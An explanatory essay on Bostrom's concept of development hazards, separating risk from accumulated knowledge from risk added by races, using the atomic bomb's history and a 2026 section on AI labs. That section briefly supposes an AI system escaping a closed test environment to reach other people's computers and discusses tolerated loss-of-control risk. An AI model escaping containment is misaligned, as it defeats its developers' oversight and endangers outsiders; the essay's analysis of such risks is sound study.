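# Development hazards: how progress in knowledge creates risk without a race

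## What a development hazard is

A development hazard is a risk that comes from progress in knowledge. Researchers add findings to a field over years or decades until the findings together let people do something they could not do before. The new ability then leads to harm through accident, misuse or ordinary use on a very large scale. The risk exists whether or not these people have rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the category in *Information Hazards* (2011).

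Nuclear physics is the standard example. In the early twentieth century physicists worked out quantum theory and the structure of the atom, many of them for the pleasure of discovery. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program, used their results to build the atomic bombs that killed perhaps 200,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki after August 1945. (An official 1946 estimate put immediate deaths at 105,000; the number of later deaths from radiation is still disputed.) A race did play a part, because many of the scientists who joined the project feared a German bomb. But the physicists who did the earlier basic research weren't trying to defeat an enemy, and the ability to release nuclear energy remained after the war ended.

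### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom writes that progress in a field of knowledge can bring "enhanced technological, organizational, or economic capabilities", and that these can have bad consequences "independently of any particular extant competitive context".

The "field of knowledge" can be any field. Bostrom starts from the premise that technological innovation and economic growth both come from accumulated information, ideas and insights, so he does not distinguish between applied work and basic research. A theorist can therefore contribute to a development hazard without ever thinking about weapons.

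A capability is something that people become able to do. The most familiar kind is technological and comes from a device or technique, such as a machine that assembles DNA to order. An organizational capability lets somebody coordinate or direct large numbers of people. For example, social science could give a government the ability to predict what sets off an uprising. Economic capability means greater wealth and productive power, and it can cause trouble without weapons or ill will. In Bostrom's example, medical and agricultural progress lowers infant mortality, which can lead to overpopulation and, in turn, affect conflict, income per head and the environment. This is probably the weakest of his examples as a forecast, since birth rates have generally fallen where child mortality has fallen, but it shows that the definition covers more than sinister-looking breakthroughs.

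The "negative consequences" Bostrom describes can range from the trivial to the existential, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and no one has to intend them. He mentions technologies likely to cause a severe accident as well as technologies that many different individuals, groups or states could easily abuse.

Development hazards can arise without any existing competition, unlike adversarial hazards, in which a particular rival or enemy grows stronger relative to us.

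Bostrom's 2011 paper is about information hazards in general, which are risks that arise when true information spreads, or might spread, and either does harm itself or enables someone to do harm. Its examples range from military secrets to the ending of a film that somebody has not yet seen. Bostrom sorts these hazards first by the form in which the information travels and then by its effect. Development hazard is the only entry in its group in the sorting by effect.

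Data hazards are a category based on the form of the information. The danger comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Bostrom also describes idea hazards, where a general idea is enough, as the idea of a fission bomb might be for a well-prepared developer who can work out the details. Development hazards belong to a separate classification that overlaps with this one, so a single publication can be both a data hazard and a contribution to a development hazard. The difference matters most for preventing harm. An editor or database keeper can identify and withhold hazardous data, but a development hazard may have no single item to withhold, because the danger lies in what a whole field has made possible, and each paper that led there may have been harmless on its own.

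### The fields in question

Bostrom discusses biotechnology at more length than any field except nuclear physics. It gives medicine badly needed tools against disease and malnutrition, but it could also give people weapons of mass destruction. In 2011 he pointed to DNA synthesis machines, which were becoming better and easier to obtain while the genomes of several very dangerous pathogens were already public. DNA synthesis is an enabling technology, a general tool that makes many other capabilities easier to achieve, including dangerous ones.

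An advanced form of molecular nanotechnology, the hoped-for construction of materials and machines at the scale of molecules, might allow weapons more powerful than hydrogen bombs. Artificial intelligence might surpass human intelligence and so become extremely powerful. Bostrom has a separate label for dangers that come from a program's own cognitive ability, but he adds that his scheme also covers them in the same way as the dangers of any other potentially dangerous technology.

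His next examples are technologies for monitoring and modifying behavior, including surveillance systems, face and voice recognition, lie detection, psychoactive drugs, genetic engineering and neural implants. He thinks that in the worst case these could support new and permanent forms of totalitarianism, perhaps worldwide. His last examples come from ordinary medicine and agriculture.

Bostrom states that a development can carry a risk without being bad on balance, and that people may still be right to pursue it vigorously. In the paper's closing discussion, he adds that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, because ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater. He does not try to measure how common or serious the various hazards are.

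This definition is so broad that it gives little guidance. If agronomy and infant medicine qualify, it is hard to think of a productive field that does not. The explanatory essay *What are information hazards?* makes the same complaint about the parent term, and advises against applying it to all biological research. The complaint seems right, because calling a field a source of development hazards is of little use until somebody has described the capability, who would have it and how harm would follow.

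### Dual-use research

Development hazards are related to dual-use research, a concept with a longer history in science policy, which refers to research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, gives a hypothetical case. A philanthropist pays for work that makes scientific institutions more effective, perhaps trials of better ways to award grants. Research speeds up, and people become healthier and richer. But one of the discoveries that arrive early allows individuals to engineer powerful biological weapons. The same acceleration produced the benefits and the dangerous discovery, although the philanthropist, the grant officers and the researchers all wanted the benefits.

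Development hazards only partly overlap with dual-use research. "Dual use" implies that someone uses a result for a bad purpose. A development hazard can also arise when everyone uses a result as its inventors hoped, as with lower infant mortality, or when an experiment goes wrong without anyone intending harm.

### Von Neumann and Joy

The idea is much older than the name. The mathematician John von Neumann (1955) argued in *Can we survive technology?* that the world had entered a crisis not caused by accidents or human error. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, he wrote, industrial societies had absorbed the strains of new technology by spreading over more territory and joining into larger political units. Faster machines and communications extended the area an operation affected more than they shortened the time it took. The size of the earth limited this expansion,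 and by the 1940s technology had nearly reached that limit. He described the environment in which progress had to take place as now "both undersized and underorganized".

Von Neumann was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and tension with the Soviet Union was much on his mind. Yet his argument did not depend on that rivalry or on the bomb. Energy, automation, communications and climate control were all useful in themselves and could all serve destruction. "Technological power, technological efficiency as such, is an ambivalent achievement," he wrote, and its danger was intrinsic. He had no faith in bans, because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. He expected whatever safety there was to come from a long series of small, correct decisions and from new political institutions.

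Some of his forecasts have not come true. He thought that energy might be free within a few decades, and that by then people would probably be intervening in the climate on a scale hard to imagine. Energy is not free, and nobody deliberately controls the climate. But he warned readers that most first guesses about the effects of new technology are wrong, and his general argument does not depend on these two forecasts.

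Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, came closer to the present concept in a Wired essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). Joy worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He wrote that in each field, a series of small, individually sensible advances adds up to great power and, with it, great danger. Unlike nuclear weapons, these technologies would not require rare materials or closely guarded information, and because their products might copy themselves, a single release could do enormous damage. Joy coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for this prospect.

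Joy also said explicitly that no enemy was needed. The builders of the first atomic bomb believed they were racing Hitler, whereas the developers of the new technologies were following "our habits, our desires, our economic system, and our competitive need to know". That last motive does involve some competition, and Joy feared that a real arms race might still develop. He proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, and his model was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons.

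Joy's timetable has also partly failed. He thought a breakthrough in molecular "assemblers", machines able to build almost any product from its molecules up, was quite likely within twenty years, but 2020 passed without one. This is a reason to avoid confident dates, and a weaker reason to avoid assuming that every imaginable technology is on its way. It doesn't weaken his account of how danger builds up through steps that each look reasonable.

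### The urn of inventions and the vulnerable world hypothesis

Neither of these essays makes a claim precise enough to be true or false. Bostrom tries to make one in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He begins by comparing human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. White balls are beneficial, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilization that invents it.

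Most of the balls so far have been white, and Bostrom regards their combined effect on human life as overwhelmingly positive. He knows of no civilization that its own inventions have destroyed, although European ships and weapons came close to a black ball for many indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, who had invented neither. He attributes the absence of a black ball to luck rather than to special care. His main evidence is nuclear weapons, which proved to be a gray ball because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult to produce. The people who began the research had no control over this physical requirement.

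"Technology" here includes machines, scientific ideas, institutional designs, organizational techniques and ideologies. The 2011 definition is similarly broad and includes organizational and economic capabilities.

The color of a ball depends partly on the world into which people draw it. A weapon that anyone could make at home would be far more dangerous in a society that could not see or stop the few people who wanted to use it. Bostrom builds this into the formal statement. The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The exception is a civilization that has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition is a world order with three features:

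1. *Limited capacity for preventive policing.* States lack means of surveillance and interception reliable enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to carry out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 percent of the population strongly oppose.
2. *Limited capacity for global governance.* The world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems or protect global commons, above all where countries see vital security interests at stake.
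3. *Diverse motivations.* There are a great many actors, with the usual human spread of motives. Many of them act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, which today would be about 1.2 billion people, or a fall in world output of more than 50 percent that lasts for over a decade. This is well short of extinction. Bostrom chose this threshold because he wants to know what would justify drastic changes in policing and government, and he thinks a catastrophe of this size would outweigh reasonable objections to them. He mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis, with existential catastrophe in place of devastation, but does not focus on it.

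The hypothesis is a conditional, and it does not imply that civilization is doomed, because development might stop or the world might leave the semi-anarchic condition in time. Bostrom calls it "an open question" whether the hypothesis is true, but adds that the evidence gives nobody good reason to be confident that it is false. The urn metaphor does not support a stronger claim. Imagining the balls as already in the urn makes a black one easy to picture, but gives no way to estimate how many black balls there are.

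The hypothesis also covers some cases that are not development hazards, such as a military technology that gives an advantage to whichever of two rivals strikes first. Apart from these cases, Bostrom's two papers describe four ways knowledge leads to harm: accidents, wider access to means of destruction, mass adoption of useful inventions whose side effects add up, and control over people.

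## Telling it apart from the dangers of a race

Two countries that compete to build a weapon run risks that neither would run alone. Either may attack the other, and both may cut their safety testing short. A development hazard is the danger that would remain without the competition. Most dangerous technologies carry both kinds of risk, so separating them takes some care.

### Bostrom's criterion

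Bostrom's 2011 typology classifies a risk as adversarial if the harm is a rival's gain in relative strength, and as a development hazard if the harm is a likely accident or widespread abuse.

Adversarial hazards depend on relative position and don't always involve hostility. In one of Bostrom's examples, a rival job applicant knew more and got the job. The United States relies unusually heavily on electronics, so weapons that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse would help its adversaries more than they would help the United States. Bostrom suggests that the country might therefore choose not to pursue them aggressively.

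A country's own research can also strengthen its enemies, because discoveries leak. Suppose the country with the most advanced weapons can keep only about one generation of them secret from its enemy. Introducing new generations faster would not lengthen its lead, but both countries would reach more destructive weapons sooner.

### The coordination test

An easier way to apply the criterion is to ask whether the danger would remain if all the developers were one well-coordinated body in which nobody gained by finishing before a colleague. A danger that would remain is a development hazard, while one that would disappear came from the rivalry.

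Bostrom uses almost the same idea in his 2019 paper to define accidental catastrophe. A "Type-0" vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk, whose discovery leads by default to unintended devastation. He adds the condition that the disaster must come from bad luck and not from a failure of coordination. Even if the key actors had been adequately coordinated, they would have gone ahead because they mistakenly believed that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

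The imaginary body chooses its own pace, so it might test for longer than rivals do or drop the project. Only the danger that remains after those choices counts as a development hazard. The thought experiment unites only the developers and leaves terrorists, careless customers and later governments as they are. Uniting them too would rule out abuse by assumption, and Bostrom clearly counts widespread abuse as a development hazard.

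Coordination would remove one danger that has little to do with rivalry. Laboratories with identical goals may judge a risky experiment differently, and the most optimistic one may go ahead alone, which Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse. A coordinated body would make one decision for all of them. Testing whether coordination would remove a danger therefore slightly overstates the effect of rivalry wherever honest disagreement is common.

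### What a race adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to develop artificial intelligence. The model also fits other technology races in which arriving first brings a large advantage.

Each of *n* teams has a skill level, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

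When *µ* is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by dropping precautions, but a reckless team can easily overtake a more skilled one when *µ* is small.

Suppose first that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e*. Against this gain the team must set the extra chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when gain and cost are equal:

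*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

This holds while *µ* is smaller than *e* × *n*. Above that, every team chooses complete safety. Adding teams lowers *s* because each team becomes less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own project dangerous but gains just as much from reducing safety.

Information about skill changes the result. A team that knows only its own skill takes more risk the weaker it is. If every team knows every other team's skill, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, and a narrow lead makes for a dangerous project. With *µ* at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

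| Number of teams | No team knows any skill level | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the enmity lowers the five-team figures to 20, 44 and 45 percent. Complete ignorance is never worse than the alternatives, but the model's other patterns have exceptions. If enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only their own skill. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and a weak team seldom beats four others.

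Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a team's position in a race affects its caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. This was a game, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a real laboratory.

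The model leaves out development hazards. All its danger comes from rivalry, because in the model complete safety guarantees success and the only drawback of precautions is a worse place in the race. A sole team would have nobody to beat, so it would choose complete safety and never cause a disaster.

### Splitting the total

For a real technology, both parts have to go into the sum:

total risk = risk under coordination + increment from rivalry

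All the numbers in this example are invented. A coordinated body would test a new technology for twelve years before releasing it, while three rivals would release it after three years. The table gives the probability of each kind of catastrophe, assuming that at most one of them happens.

| Catastrophe (invented numbers) | One coordinated body | Three rivals | Increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 2% | 9% | 7 points |
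| Misuse by outsiders | 3% | 4% | 1 point |
| Attack by one rival on another | 0% | 6% | 6 points |
| Total | 5% | 19% | 14 points |

A treaty that ended the rivalry would lower the total from 19 to 5 percent. Only 6 of those 14 points are adversarial hazard in the strict sense, which is the danger from a rival's greater strength. The other 8 are accidents and misuse that haste has made more likely. The remaining 5 percent is the development hazard, and reducing it would take other measures, such as better tests or controls on who may buy the technology.

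The increment could in principle be negative. Rivals who inspect each other's products might find a flaw that a sole developer would have missed.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) makes a similar split for three competing AI laboratories. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research speed, they take 69 months and the probability falls to 6 percent. The increment from racing is therefore 69 percentage points. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from another group's illustrative scenario, and Gan states that they are not estimates of the real risk.

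How much of the risk comes from the race depends partly on how long the laboratories can agree to delay and whether the extra time makes the technology safer. If they could agree to a delay of at most twelve months, the risk under their common rule would be 47 percent instead of 6 percent. If safety research produced no useful knowledge as time passed, neither racing nor coordinated laboratories would slow down, and the whole risk would be a development hazard.

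Gan's common rule also serves the laboratories' joint interests and leaves out the losses and benefits to everyone else. A body acting for the public might choose a different speed. The coordination test should likewise specify whose interests count, because a cartel can coordinate perfectly and still impose large risks on outsiders.

The two parts of the sum are not independent causes either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes race dynamics as an amplifier, whatever the particular AI failure. If a technology could not go wrong, hurrying could not cause accidents. The subtraction measures how much risk would disappear if the rivalry ended, which is not quite the same as how much the rivalry caused on its own.

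### Hard cases

Fear of a rival drove the decision to build the atomic bomb. Bostrom thinks the Manhattan Project scientists' fear of a German bomb was reasonable given what they knew, although it proved unfounded. But they kept working after Germany's defeat. Richard Feynman, one of the physicists, later thought he had been right to join but wrong not to reconsider once it was clear that Germany could be beaten without the bomb. President Truman, who decided to use the bomb, may have had several motives of his own.

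A coordinated world body would have had no German project to fear in 1942, and it would probably have moved more slowly or built only reactors. By this test, rivalry explains much of why the bomb arrived in 1945. But physicists would have gone on learning about fission in a peaceful world, and states would sooner or later have had to decide what to do with that knowledge, so the lasting ability to make such weapons came from the growth of physics.

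"Castle Bravissimo" is an imaginary disaster that Bostrom named after Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test that was more than twice as powerful as its designers had calculated. In his scenario, the first nuclear explosion ignites the atmosphere and ends life on earth. (Manhattan Project scientists did study this possibility and correctly concluded that it would not happen.) Bostrom then supposes that careful work had shown a 1 percent chance of ignition, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they might still have gone ahead for fear that a 1 percent risk would not deter Hitler and that he would end up with the only bomb.

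Bostrom does not count this as a clear case of accidental catastrophe, because the leaders would have taken the risk under pressure from a rival. A coordinated body would have waited, perhaps forever. But if everyone had overlooked the danger, that body would have gone ahead too, and the explosion would have been a development hazard.

The 2011 criterion and the coordination test also give different results in this case. A burning atmosphere is a severe accident, so by the criterion it looks like a development hazard whatever the reason for testing the bomb. The coordination test is more useful here because it points to a remedy, an agreement to wait. There is some doubt about how reckless the rival was. According to the German armaments minister Albert Speer, the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway chain reaction with Hitler, and the possibility may have made Hitler less keen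 on the bomb.

A technology that rewards striking first is easier to classify. Its danger comes from rivalry, even if much of the underlying knowledge comes from civilian research, because a single coordinated body would have no opponent to strike. Such a technology creates one kind of "Type-2a" vulnerability, Bostrom's term for a level of technology at which powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. He imagines a Cold War in which either side could easily track the other's missile submarines and neither could detect a launch in time. Whoever struck first might destroy the enemy's weapons and survive, so mutual fear could start a war that neither side wanted. Bostrom notes that advances in remote sensing, data processing and drones are already threatening nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals.

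Climate change involves conflicting incentives but no race, because there is no prize for emitting first. People burn fuel because it is convenient or profitable, and most of the harm falls on others, building up from an enormous number of small emissions. Bostrom calls this pattern "Type-2b". If all engine manufacturers joined one coordinated body that kept selling engines, billions of customers would still have the same reasons to use them. The hazard therefore passes the test, provided that the test unites only developers and not users. An agreement among users or their governments could still reduce it, so a development hazard can also be a coordination problem.

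### Artificial intelligence in 2026

AI development has both kinds of danger, and its leading companies talk about both. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the leading laboratories must slow down. In a second essay, published on November 30, he asked for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a government power to block training or release. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, he wrote that only a legal mandate could ensure universal compliance. This is a complaint about competition. As Gan summarizes the objection from inside the industry, a laboratory that slows down may lose its commercial lead to a rival.

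The companies have an interest in this account. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because startups, unlike large companies, could not afford to comply with the rules. In September the Chinese state newspaper Global Times gave market dominance as the real motive in its investigation *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), though the newspaper has an interest as well.

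Anthropic did accept a delay for the sake of its position. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next main model by at least six weeks to strengthen safeguards, and said that no safety incident had caused the delay. Smaller research projects continued. Some delay is therefore possible despite competition. But six weeks is a short time, and in Gan's model one laboratory's restraint achieves far less than the same rule applied to all.

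*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that some officials could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. This resembles the Castle Bravissimo case, but with a much higher probability of disaster. The paper also predicts that a race would leave less time for safety research and encourage secrecy.

Other worries would remain for a sole developer. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". That worry would apply even if only one company were developing AI. Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption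 standards. Experts said that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to set up an emergency review group. A sole developer would have found the same weakness and had to decide whom to tell.

Failures during testing are harder to attribute. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin connects the sudden public alarm with a series of incidents and new warnings from researchers. If an AI system gets out of a closed test environment and reaches other people's computers, its developer has failed to predict or contain it, which is as worrying for a sole developer as for a company with rivals. But if the developer shortened its checks to keep up with a competitor, part of the risk comes from the race. Judging how much requires knowing how the developer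 prepared the test and what it would have done with more time.

In an international rivalry, the leader's progress also helps its followers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. If so, slowing American development would also slow China's somewhat, much as Bostrom's military leader speeds up its enemy by advancing. The estimate is uncertain, but it weakens the common assumption that China gains a month on the United States for every month of American delay.

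Competition between developers and the growth of knowledge itself both seem to contribute substantially to AI risk. There is no good evidence of exactly how much each contributes, because nobody has observed a world with a single AI developer.

### Objections to the distinction

Bostrom calls the line between development hazards and adversarial risks "somewhat vague" and says that some technologies pose both. This vagueness would be a serious problem for sorting technologies into two categories, but it matters less for dividing up a risk, since a mixed case has two positive terms. Those terms are hard to measure because the risk under coordination is the risk in a hypothetical world. People who agree on every fact about the present may still disagree about how a coordinated body would behave.

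A stronger objection is that science is always competitive. Researchers want to publish first, and their careers depend on it. When Szilard asked other physicists before the war to withhold findings on fission, some objected because they wanted to publish their own work. Bostrom concedes that even a freak disaster in a particle accelerator might be partly due to national competition for prestige, which is one reason high-energy physics gets funded.

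Competition for priority does affect when discoveries are made, and timing can matter. If a technology is dangerous every month until someone builds a defense, even a month's delay in its discovery could help. Rivalry therefore adds some of the risk in ordinary science, and the amount it adds is probably never exactly zero. But if a single institute made the same dangerous discovery five years later, with no prize at stake, people could still misuse it. The objection reduces the share of risk that counts as a development hazard but doesn't eliminate it.

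The word "extant" in Bostrom's definition causes a different problem, because a new capability may create a rivalry where none exists yet. Two friendly countries might become enemies because each fears what the other could do with the capability. If every future rivalry counted as adversarial, very little misuse would count as a development hazard, since anyone who attacks us becomes an enemy.

It is better to take the word literally and apply the test at a particular date. We imagine that the developers who exist on that date become one body and that the world can then change, including by splitting into hostile camps. A nuclear physicist in 1930 could have counted a future arms race among the hazards of the field without being able to name the countries in it. By 1950 the United States and the Soviet Union both had the bomb, and the danger that either would use a better one against the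 other was adversarial. The label changes with the date because the possible remedies do. Each country could negotiate with a known rival in 1950, but in 1930 only institutions able to deal with rivalries in general could have helped, because there was no known rival yet.

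## How research adds up to a capability that cannot be withdrawn

In 1930 nobody had found the neutron, the uncharged particle that nuclear reactors and atomic bombs both depend on. In August 1945 the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs. The early discoveries behind those bombs had appeared in ordinary scientific journals.

### From the neutron to the bomb

James Chadwick discovered the neutron in Cambridge in 1932. The neutron has no electric charge, so atomic nuclei do not repel it, and it is well suited to changing them. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) lists the main discoveries that followed.

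| Date | Finding | Who made it | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | Bombardment can make ordinary elements radioactive | Frédéric Joliot and Irène Curie in France; Enrico Fermi in Italy | A way to alter nuclei at will |
| December 1938 | A neutron can split a uranium nucleus (fission) | Otto Hahn, Fritz Strassmann, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch | A reaction that releases a great deal of energy |
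| March 1939 | Fission releases two or three new neutrons | Groups in Paris and New York | The possibility of a chain reaction |
| 1939 | The rare isotope uranium-235 is the one that splits readily | Niels Bohr and John Wheeler | The material a bomb would need |
| June 1939 to February 1940 | A reactor would work, given a suitable moderator (a material that slows neutrons) | Groups in the US, France, Germany and the Soviet Union | A controlled chain reaction |
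| Spring 1940 | Carbon is a suitable moderator | Herbert Anderson and Fermi, now in New York | A reactor made with a common material |
| Spring 1940 | A reactor could produce a new element, plutonium, that also splits | Louis Turner at Princeton | A second bomb material |
| Spring 1940 | Enough uranium-235 for a bomb could be separated | Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain | A practicable weapon |

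The first four findings reached the journals. Physicists kept the other four secret.

After 1938 the crucial question was how many neutrons each fission releases. If two of them split other nuclei, the number of fissions doubles at every step. Eighty doublings would split about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly as many as half a kilogram of uranium contains. If, on average, fewer than one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus, the reaction dies out.

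The chemists Hahn and Strassmann wanted to know what uranium turned into when neutrons hit it. Meitner and Frisch were trying to explain the chemists' puzzling result, and Joliot's group in Paris hoped to generate industrial power. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes how fission came as a surprise even though people had talked for four decades about harnessing the energy of the atom.

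The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard foresaw an atomic weapon long before other physicists did. In 1933 he realized that an element that released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning of explosives many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. The British physicists who dismissed him had good technical reasons, since the reactions he had in mind would not have worked.

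After the discovery of fission, more people saw the danger, but most of them still thought it remote. By one account, Fermi estimated the size of the hole that a kilogram of exploding uranium would make in Manhattan, but he soon decided that a chain reaction was unlikely. Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion. The physicists who thought about a bomb in 1939 pictured one containing tons of natural uranium, and they were right that such a bomb was not close. A practical bomb became foreseeable only in the spring of 1940. Even then, Turner did not see that his paper on plutonium described the easiest way to make one.

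### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that action would seem premature to most people until it was too late. Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Szilard, by then in New York, raised secrecy again in January 1939.

On February 2 Szilard wrote to Joliot that fission might release neutrons, that this might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that a cable might follow if physicists in New York agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but said nothing about secrecy. No cable came, so the Paris group concluded that Szilard had dropped the idea, and on March 16 it published the news that fission releases neutrons.

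Fermi and Szilard's colleagues at Columbia University had made the same discovery and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* that day. Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, then persuaded a reluctant Fermi to have the journal hold them. By the end of March they had a workable plan. Authors would submit papers as usual to establish who had made a discovery first, but journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists agreed to help. Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a group in Washington promised to withhold its future results.

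Joliot refused in early April. The official American history of the bomb, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes his refusal to an American publication. Weart found more reasons in letters and interviews. A mistaken press release had led the French to think that Americans had already published the main result. The French also believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact whose only visible backers were two refugees. They worried that if others published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also thought copies of private manuscripts would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

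On April 22 the Paris group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). In response, George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and scientists in Germany sent two letters to government offices. Soviet physicists may also have been reacting to the paper when they wrote to their Academy of Sciences. Szilard's campaign to keep such results unpublished had nearly succeeded, and its failure helped start official nuclear research in at least two countries.

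Secrecy worked better in 1940. George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had ruled against it the year before, asked Fermi not to publish his measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi was furious but complied. German physicists measured carbon later that year, got it wrong, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

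In June 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks, his committee of physicists controlled everything that American journals published on the subject, without government involvement.

An adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable, as Bostrom points out. In early 1942, Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, looked through foreign journals for responses to his work. He found none, and noticed that the names of leading American physicists had disappeared too. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April. Soviet intelligence had already learned of Western bomb research by September 1941, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*,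 so Flerov's letter was not Moscow's first warning.

### Results that combine

Controlling nuclear physics was hard partly because building the bomb required much more than nuclear physics. In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes how the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos hired an entomologist and other biologists because they knew how to handle very small samples, the only form in which plutonium then existed. Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on the motion of fluids, supplied much of the physical intuition that the nuclear physicists lacked.

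Bostrom expects the same of other dangerous technologies. Makers of biological weapons would draw on virology, medicine, genetics and biochemistry, and nanotechnologists on materials science, chemistry and protein engineering. AI researchers benefit from neuroscience, probability theory and semiconductor physics. Economic growth contributes to all three by funding research and the education of researchers. The history of the bomb fits this pattern well, though Bostrom lists contributing fields rather than tracing how any particular invention came about.

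Researchers find it hard to recognize which of their results are dangerous. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley reported that neutrons turn uranium into a new element, neptunium. This was the first step in the process that Turner had predicted would lead to plutonium. Turner had just agreed to hold back his paper, but McMillan and Abelson published theirs because they did not see the connection with fission.

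### Independent discovery

Keeping a discovery secret gains little time if somebody else is about to make it. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Such lists can exaggerate how common independent discovery is, because people credited with "the same" invention have often made rather different things, and because the lists leave out discoveries that only one person was close to making.

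Fission research gives better evidence. Groups in Paris and New York found the fission neutrons within a few weeks of each other, so silence in New York alone would have achieved almost nothing. Between June 1939 and February 1940, physicists in four countries worked out that a reactor was possible. They had all started from the same published physics, but none of them published the result, so they could not have copied it from a journal.

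If one group keeps a discovery secret, another can soon make it too. Suppose, for illustration, that five groups each have an independent 30 percent chance per year of making a discovery. If one succeeds and says nothing, the chance that at least one of the other four will succeed within a year is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent.

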